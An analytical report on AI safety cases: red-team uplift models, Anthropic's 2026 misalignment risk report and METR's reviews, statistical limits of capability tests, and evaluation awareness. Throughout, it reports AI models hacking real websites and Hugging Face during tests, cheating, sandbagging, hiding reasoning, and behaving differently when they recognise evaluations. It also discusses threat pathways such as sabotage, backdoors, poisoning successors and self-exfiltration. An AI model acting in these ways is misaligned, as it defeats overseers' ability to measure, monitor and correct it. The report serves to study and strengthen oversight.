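### Turning red-team results into a risk estimate

Once a model is too capable for an inability argument, the developer can base its safety case on safeguards instead. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere work through such an argument for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help people do serious harm. They examine how red-teaming could show that the safeguards keep the risk low.

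In the example, the developer addresses that question by having red-teamers try to get harmful requests answered and estimating how much work it takes them. It then puts that estimate into an "uplift model", a calculation of how far the extra work would deter or defeat real attackers. Such tests are usually reported as refusal rates, which don't settle the question because attackers can retry. At Astra's refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who tried eight times would get through about half the time, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

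Suppose, as a made-up example, that 200 people a year would seriously attempt a certain attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 1% chance with unrestricted use of the model. The expected number of successes is 0.2 a year without the model and 2 with an unprotected model, so the model adds 1.8 a year.

Now suppose red-teamers need ten hours to get one forbidden answer past the safeguards, and an attacker needs fifty answers. The attacker would have to spend 500 hours using the model. If 180 of the 200 attackers would rather work without the model, they account for 0.18 expected successes a year, and the 20 who persist account for 0.2. The total is 0.38 a year, which is 0.18 more than if none of them had the model. That increase is a tenth of what the model added without safeguards.

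Only the ten-hour figure came from a test. The number of attackers, their chances of success and their patience are all estimates. If there were 2,000 attackers instead of 200, the model would add ten times as much risk, but the red-team results would be the same. The final risk figure is therefore much less certain than the red-team measurement.

The calculation is more useful for tracking changes. The hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming after release and updates the estimate. If someone publishes a trick that cuts ten hours of work to ten minutes, the attacker's total falls from 500 hours to about eight, and the added risk rises back towards 1.8. The developer then has grounds to act before anyone carries out an attack.

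All this assumes that the safeguards are switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, eleven months after the filters were introduced. Even skilled red-teamers would not have discovered this by testing the filters, because the filters may work perfectly on the traffic that passes through them. A safeguards case needs separate evidence, probably from system logs, that the safeguards cover all the traffic they should.

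### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 contains an argument about misalignment that is structured much like a safety case. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic considers Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and plans to use it only internally.

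The threat is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might misuse that access in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways. A model could sabotage safety research or deliberately do it poorly, hide backdoors in code, or poison the training data of its successors. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unsupervised on Anthropic's own. It could also undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments.

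Anthropic divides the risk from these pathways into three parts. One is misalignment that it already knows about. Another is unknown misalignment that is "pervasive", meaning that it would show up across a broad range of situations. The remainder is unknown misalignment that is "context-dependent", appearing only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each part:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nothing prevents

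thezvi objects that this is only accounting, true by definition and of little use if nobody can measure the factors. It does at least make clear what each of Anthropic's eight numbered claims has to establish.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Capability evaluations |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehaviour that Anthropic has observed so far |
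| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, training experiments, reasoning about the training process, and an alignment assessment that includes propensity evaluations |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the evidence for Claim 3, plus judgement about how hard a successful attempt would be |
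| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring of internal use, and tests of the monitors |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it if misalignment is pervasive | Mostly judgement, with help from Claim 1 |
| 7. The eight pathways cover the threats well enough | Judgement |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low | Reasoning about difficulty and motive |

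#### The claim that holds up the others

Evaluations matter most in Claim 1, an inability argument within the larger case about covert capabilities, which are abilities to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving signs that the overseers would notice. Anthropic tested whether its models could reason without writing the reasoning down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, and misbehave only at chosen moments. The models did poorly on these tests. The company's February report had put its prior expectations first and its alignment assessment second. Those expectations came from experience with earlier models and from the incentives in training.

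In several later claims, Anthropic infers that its models are not severely misaligned because it would have seen signs of severe misalignment and has seen none. This inference holds only if the models are bad at hiding misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too.

Claim 1 is hard to test because a model with strong covert capabilities might use them in the test. thezvi makes this objection, although he thinks the claim is probably true for now. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes its models may recognise evaluations more often than its researchers can detect. The report also discloses that Anthropic exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training. That pressure can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, and Claim 1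 depends on reading that reasoning.

#### Evidence from outside the tests

Claim 3 draws on a wider range of evidence. Anthropic argues that Mythos 5 and Model 2 resemble earlier models that showed no severe, pervasive misalignment. It has also deliberately trained misaligned models, and their misalignment was not subtle, which suggests that severe misalignment would be easy to spot. The company became less confident of this after the Hugging Face breach.

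Any one of these lines of evidence can fail without the others failing, so together they are stronger evidence than any one alone. They are not fully independent, though, because the record of earlier models is reassuring only if those models weren't hiding anything either.

A different danger with the alignment assessment is that a developer that knows how it will measure alignment may unintentionally train the model to do well on the measurement. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment and published the review, which thezvi notes also raised this concern.

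The evidence on known misalignment is mainly a record of incidents, which Anthropic interprets as models trying too hard to complete their tasks. Anthropic published the report before reviewing the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK AI Security Institute, so the record had a gap.

Claim 5 rests partly on the argument that a model would probably have to misbehave many times to do catastrophic but reversible harm from inside Anthropic. Some of those attempts would happen in monitored settings, and Anthropic would need to catch only one. If a monitor has just a 20% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of missing all of twenty is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The independence assumption is the weak point, because a blind spot that hides one attempt may hide them all.

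thezvi offers a case that fits. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a large review of old records, prompted by events at OpenAI. He adds that early signs of a dangerous plan might look like the ordinary misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates, in which case catching one attempt would not stop the rest.

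His objection to Claim 7 is harder to answer. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then explained how it had dealt with each, so its success on those eight is little evidence about a threat that isn't on the list. The threat model also focuses on deliberate harm and excludes honest mistakes. He thinks most of the damage in the events leading to the Hugging Face breach was a side effect of models pursuing other goals.

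#### How the claims became a rating

Anthropic's argument leads to a rating of "very low" for the risk from the eight pathways. The company gave that rating in February, but this time it chose "low" because it was unsure of the argument. That seems the right way to treat a chain of plausible but mostly unmeasured claims. As thezvi observes, the overall rating couldn't have been much better anyway, because Claim 8 puts the risk from engineered misalignment alone at "low".

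#### METR's review

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. thezvi summarized the outcome in a heading, which said that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence as Anthropic presented it, but they could not check the evidence itself. Their agreement therefore supports the reasoning more than the facts it relies on. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they clarified some wording and improved a point of method in response to Anthropic's comments,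 but changed no conclusions.

An earlier review had found a weakness in the same kind of argument. In March, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness. METR reviewed two drafts and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second. This process resembles review in nuclear power and aviation, where safety arguments are revised in response to criticism before anyone relies on them.

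METR reviewed the August report's separate section on automated research with much fuller access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### The safety engineers' objection

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Their main objection is that the AI literature mostly treats the case as a justification that the developer writes once the model exists, when deciding whether to release it. In established practice, the case begins before anyone builds the system, and it shapes the design.

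They compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test how an engine copes with a bird strike, but passing tests is only one part of the case that an aircraft is safe to fly. The aircraft is safe because engineers made a long series of decisions that reduced the danger. Frontier developers, on this account, call a model safe because they looked for problems at the end and found none.

The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft relied on a good record. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that those responsible for the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that confirms what its writers already believed.

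Some of the other complaints are about specific proposals. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning successful arguments into hard standards, but safety cases were developed as an alternative to fixed rules. They also proposed that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The ministry's view is a reason for caution, but an opposing argument is especially needed when the same company builds a model, tests it and profits from its release.

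They also dispute a suggestion by Hilton and colleagues that safety arguments based on an organisation's culture and training suit only low-capability systems. They argue that the competence of the people running a powerful system matters more if nobody can see inside it. Anthropic's missing filters are evidence for this, because they were an operational failure that no test of a model would have caught.

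Feakins and colleagues also argue that if AI safety cases share so little with those in nuclear power and aviation, developers can't cite those industries' records as a reason to trust AI safety cases. That conclusion seems correct whether or not one accepts their individual complaints.

#### What defenders can say

AI developers lack the knowledge that classical safety cases rely on. An aircraft engineer can explain why a thicker blade survives a bird strike, but an AI developer usually can't say in advance how a change in training will alter what a model is able or inclined to do. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that AI disrupts classical safety cases because model behaviour can change with scale, prompting or further training, and because a business that builds on another company's model may find that the model has changed without notice. They conclude that a safety case for AI must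 draw on discoveries made through testing and that its authors must keep updating it.

Feakins and colleagues anticipate the appeal to novelty and answer that the lessons still apply. They are right about at least some decisions. A developer can remove material on weapons from the training data, or avoid an architecture that would make the model's reasoning unreadable. Both choices come before any pre-deployment evaluation, and both affect how dangerous the model will be or how easily anyone could detect the danger. A developer who starts the safety case at release can record such choices in it, but it is too late for the case to influence them.

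Another reply is that the early papers were deliberately narrow. Clymer and colleagues wrote about deployment decisions and said that others could adapt their framework to training decisions. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed the whole life of a system. Practice has also changed since 2024. Anthropic's August argument includes claims about how it trained the models, and the company must keep issuing new reports. This is closer to what the engineers want, although the report still assesses models that already exist.

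Some critics object to the safety case format itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could stop testing after producing one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues think both objections apply to AI safety cases but not to the original practice, in which engineers collect evidence about risks throughout development and after release. The Nimrod case shows that the original practice can fail in this way too, so its rules don't guarantee that people won't write a safety case to reach a predetermined conclusion.

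In the engineers' version, the developer starts with a list of hazards, assesses each one, decides how to control and monitor it, and sets an acceptable level of risk. The developer then builds the safety case from those decisions.

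## How much a test result can prove

Most AI safety cases include a step where testers tried to get a model to do something dangerous and the model failed. How much that failure proves depends on how often and how well they tried, how closely the task resembled the real danger, and how long ago they ran the test. Errors on any of these points can be large, and the size of some can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

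### How many failures are enough

Suppose a company has its model try to break into a test network 30 times, and the model fails every time. If the model's chance of success is p per attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, or about 3/n. So after 30 failures, the model could still have a success rate of nearly 10%.

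Even low success rates matter, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A test of 30 attempts would record no successes about 55% of the time.

| Failures, with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
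| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a one-in-ten chance of getting in, testers need nearly 30 failures for each attempt the attacker can make, or nearly 3,000 in total. Few companies will run a long hacking exercise that many times.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Thirty runs against one network provide little evidence about other networks, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the table shows. On the other hand, if the model fails every time because it lacks one piece of knowledge, the attacker's hundredth attempt will fail too.

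Repetition also helps more when the attacker can recognise a success. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Letting models answer again raised their scores by 25.2 percentage points when they were told after each answer whether it was right, and by 9.3 points when they were not. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, while someone trying to grow a virus may wait days to find out and has to pay for each failure. The 100-attempt column is therefore a better guide to hacking than to biology.

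Similar arithmetic limits what testers can learn about very reliable models. In January, METR (2026) estimated that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length. For the measurement to work, far fewer than 1% of those tasks could have faulty answers. If 2% did, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to conclude that it doesn't reach 99% at any task length.

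### How hard the testers tried

More attempts won't reveal abilities that the test setup keeps a model from using. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. When other researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

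Other gaps are smaller but still large enough to change a decision. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. It also notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its best-known study, and less on the rest. A well-funded criminal group could spend longer than that. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR has found that on some tasks the elicitation method matters much more than the model version.

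Testers also have to decide how long to let a model work, which they measure in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. McFadyen and colleagues let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 use many more tokens than published tests usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Larger budget | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 |
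| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

A larger budget doesn't always reveal hidden ability. The usual budgets in the software tests were already ample, and HealthBench scores hardly improved with 625 times the budget. But in the hacking results, which McFadyen and colleagues took from separate tests, all ten models were still improving on short exercises when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On a long simulated attack, three of five were still improving near 100 million. In those cases, the final score depends on where the testers stopped and is weak evidence of the limit of the model's ability. Newer models also reached higher scores with large budgets, so a test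 with a fixed budget may increasingly understate the ability of new models.

Generous scoring can overstate a model's capability. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted the run as a success if any of them was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Accepting any correct answer is reasonable when the user is a hacker who can see which attack works, but it exaggerates how much the model would help a novice who can't tell good advice from bad.

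### Quizzes and laboratories

Even a well-elicited score measures only the task in the test. Two trials published in February 2026 show how much the choice of task can matter. Both measured how much AI models from around mid-2025 helped novices with biology.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and design problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores.

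*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that put novices in a real laboratory. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies helped with the trial's design and operations. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded it.

The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet, and the 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody gave the participants protocols or told them which materials to use,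 and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

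This result is weak evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks together, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

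The trial makes a very large effect from those models unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one that a cautious developer might call meaningful. It also shows that a developer can't predict laboratory success directly from a quiz score. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

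Part of the gap comes from how people used the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, too, models alone often outscored the novices using them. People will presumably get better at using models, and newer models may take less skill to use, so the laboratory result could go out of date even faster than the quiz scores.

### When a model passes everything

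Quick tests lose most of their value once models answer nearly everything correctly. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the newsletter writer Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for setting the upper bound. In a January note, METR (2026) acknowledged that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the latest models.

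METR has since built harder tasks, which measure current models better but will presumably become too easy as well. A developer whose model passes every quick test can also build harder ones, or run a slow trial with people. Otherwise it has to rely on safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in biology.

Evaluators may still be able to rank models with an old test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends choosing tests that can separate one model from another, whatever the absolute scores. But near the top of the scale, a one-point gap could reflect a real advance or a couple of badly written questions.

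High scores can also come from contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions during training. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found complete questions from two of the public benchmarks online, where a developer could also collect them as training data. In tests for dangerous abilities, the resulting error is usually on the safe side, because contamination makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Contamination is riskier when a developer clears a new model by comparing it with an older one. If only the older model had memorised some of the answers, the new model could score lower and pass as safe despite being more capable.

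### How long a result lasts

A developer may find that its model is well short of a dangerous level, but the next model will be closer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

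Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can carry out intrusions that would take a skilled person 108 hours, and its current model manages 27. That is a fourfold margin, or two doublings, so it lasts about seven months. In general:

time left = doubling time × log₂(margin)

At the November rate, a tenfold margin would last a year. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days, based on models since 2023. At that pace, the fourfold margin would have lasted nearly nine months. The laboratory trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication, long enough for a more than fourfold rise at the November rate.

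The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 27-hour figure were too low by that much, the fourfold margin would really be 1.7-fold and would last less than three months.

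The pace of improvement may also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

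A different objection is that time horizons overstate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour neat tasks with checkable answers, and that the gap between test results and real work is growing. He relies partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This implies that the agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure, though the two measures differ in too many ways for an exact comparison. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

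Naam's objection is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can replace an employee for three days. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, which resemble METR's tasks more than office work does. A cyberattack has a clear goal, the attacker can see whether a step has worked, and success doesn't depend on people agreeing that the result is good.

### Whether a test can set an upper limit

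Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue from problems like these that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. If a model exploits a flaw, the testers know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed under those conditions, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its full ability. The model might succeed with better tools or further training. A model that falls just short of each skill an attack requires might also learn what it lacks from examples in its prompt.

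Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse by people. Testers then only need to get more out of the model than attackers can, rather than find the most it could ever do. Testers also have some advantages, such as versions of the model that don't refuse requests and the freedom to train it further. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, although in 2024 they thought evaluators were far from achieving it. The approach also stops working if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights, because attackers then have nearly the same advantages.

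The exception doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had drawn out, or fail a test on purpose. A test on the finished model may also come too late to address that risk. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills when the model broke into Hugging Face.

The lower bound that a test sets on a model's capability applies only to the tested task. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that success in one setting may not carry over to another, so applying the bound to any other task requires further argument.

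Their claim about upper bounds is logically correct, but they go too far when they say that failure is not strong evidence of inability. By METR's measure, GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. It would be very surprising if any scaffold let it carry out a two-day intrusion. The jump from 5% to 71% shows how much a first attempt at elicitation can underestimate a model, but not that a test with good tools and a large budget could underestimate it by as much.

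When a model fails a test, the result can set an upper limit on what it can do with a stated amount of effort over a stated period. That limit is useful when the model is far below the dangerous level, but much less useful when it is close. The hard decisions are about models that are close, so Barnett and Thiergart are right about the cases that matter most.

Developers can leave a margin for error, usually by setting an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level. The margin has to be large because the errors multiply. If attackers' tools doubled the model's time horizon, the measured horizon was too low by a factor of 2.3, and time horizons grew about 3.2-fold in the six months before the next test, the margin would have to be nearly fifteenfold. At METR's rate, models would cross that early-warning threshold about 14 months before they became dangerous. All three errors are unlikely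 to be that large at once, but the first two alone multiply to 4.6, so a fourfold margin would already be too small on the day of the test.

Stronger elicitation reduces the margin a developer needs. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores across a range of budgets instead of just one. If the scores level off well before the largest budget, the developer has some reason to think that a larger one won't help an attacker. If they are still rising, the developer knows not to treat the last score as a limit. Scores that level off do so only for the method the testers used, though, and might rise again with a different scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, so an attacker with better ones could do more.

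Forecasting could give a warning that a single test can't, if models show some weaker, measurable ability well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be shorter than the time between tests, or that there may be no gap at all. If a model needs better planning both to find simple flaws and to combine them into a serious attack, one improvement in planning could produce both abilities together. METR's trend is a partial answer to this objection, since average progress on software tasks has been fairly predictable. But a developer needs to know when a particular ability will arrive, and a model can improve smoothly on average while gaining one skill abruptly.

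Evidence from outside the tests can also support a claim that a model is limited. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two kinds that METR used for GPT-5. First, an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning. This review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also found many instances of GPT-5 cheating. Second, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, and its answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading.

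A company's answers can be accurate even if the scaffold is poor, but METR had to trust OpenAI to answer accurately. METR also expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. Records of how staff use a model are harder to fake and closer to real tasks, as OpenAI's figures on research work show, but a company can collect them only after its staff have started using the model.

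## Models that recognise tests or hold back on them

A model can distort its own test results, however good the testers' tools are. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. A model that recognises a test may still do its best.

### Which tests suffer most

Evaluation awareness undermines propensity evaluations most, because a model that suspects it is being tested can behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes finding out whether models will misbehave when given the chance as a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what they can do. A model that recognises a hacking test still has to find a security flaw, so a high capability score is usually still valid unless the model used its knowledge of the test to cheat.

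A low capability score is easier to fake than a high one, because a model can deliberately fail at something it can do, which is called sandbagging. That threatens inability arguments, which rest mainly on low scores. According to Kumari's account of Anthropic's August risk report, a model might sandbag because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. A person could also instruct it to fail.

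Developers can cause sandbagging by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) points to failed attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which may only hide the knowledge. Training a model not to refuse requests may also teach it to give poor answers instead of refusing.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and runs a propensity test that safe models pass 99% of the time and unsafe models pass 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 are safe and 891 of those pass. The other 100 are unsafe, and 20 of those pass. So 20 of the 911 models that pass are unsafe, which means a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 2%.

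Now suppose unsafe models recognise the test and pass 95% of the time. Then 95 of the 986 models that pass are unsafe, or 9.6%, and the developer has learned almost nothing. In general, by Bayes' theorem:

chance of danger after a pass = (0.1 × u) / (0.1 × u + 0.9 × 0.99)

where u is the share of tests that an unsafe model passes.

| How often an unsafe model passes | Chance of danger after one pass | After five passes | After one failure |
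|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 0.004% | 90% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 85% |
| 95% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 36% |

The column for five passes assumes that the tests are independent. Even if they are, running more of them barely helps if unsafe models recognise that they are being tested. In the bottom row, a failure still more than triples the probability that the model is unsafe, so a test may help detect unsafe models even when passing it can no longer show that a model is safe.

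The same arithmetic applies to sandbagging if "unsafe" means "able to cause the harm" and "pass" means "score low". In both cases, the developer needs to know u but has few models known to be unsafe on which to measure it.

### Whether models can tell tests from real use

In 2025, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, noticed that some models recognised its tests. When its researchers showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 the transcript of a real alignment test and asked what the conversation was for, it almost always correctly identified it as a test of alignment.

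Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement the same year by showing nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the nine scored 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that work through tasks with tools.

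Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

They also found reasons not to read much into small differences. Questions that brought out one model's awareness could work little better than chance on another, and all the models tended to judge real conversations as more authentic when Claude had written the AI's side. The 2025 and 2026 scores therefore can't show how fast awareness is growing, but both are far above chance.

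Models also represent this distinction internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier applied to the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones with scores above 0.7. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that larger models were better at detecting tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the group Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

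#### What models notice without prompting

Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test shows how well it can recognise tests when prompted. Li and colleagues treat models' scores on this question as an upper limit on what they notice unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Recorded rates of unprompted suspicion have risen considerably. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* gives a 2025 figure of about 13% for that model, counting the times it called out its testers or refused to continue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release Claude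 Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

These figures come from different tests and count different things, so they don't show a trend. Also, a model may consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is. If a model considered this as often in real work as in tests, it might behave the same way in both, and its test results would then be a fair guide to how it behaves in use. The difference between the two rates therefore matters more than either rate alone. OpenAI has measured that difference for six of its models on one safety test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models said in their reasoning that they were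 being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable real tasks.

A model that doesn't mention being tested may still recognise the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer that counted only these disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

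### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers have tried to test how suspecting an evaluation affects a model's behaviour by finding a pattern of internal activity that goes with the suspicion and weakening it while the model works. When Anthropic did this to Sonnet 4.5, Transformer reports, the model voiced suspicion much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement.

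Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. That would be reassuring about the model's motives, but it wouldn't make the test better at predicting behaviour in ordinary use, where nothing would provide that reminder.

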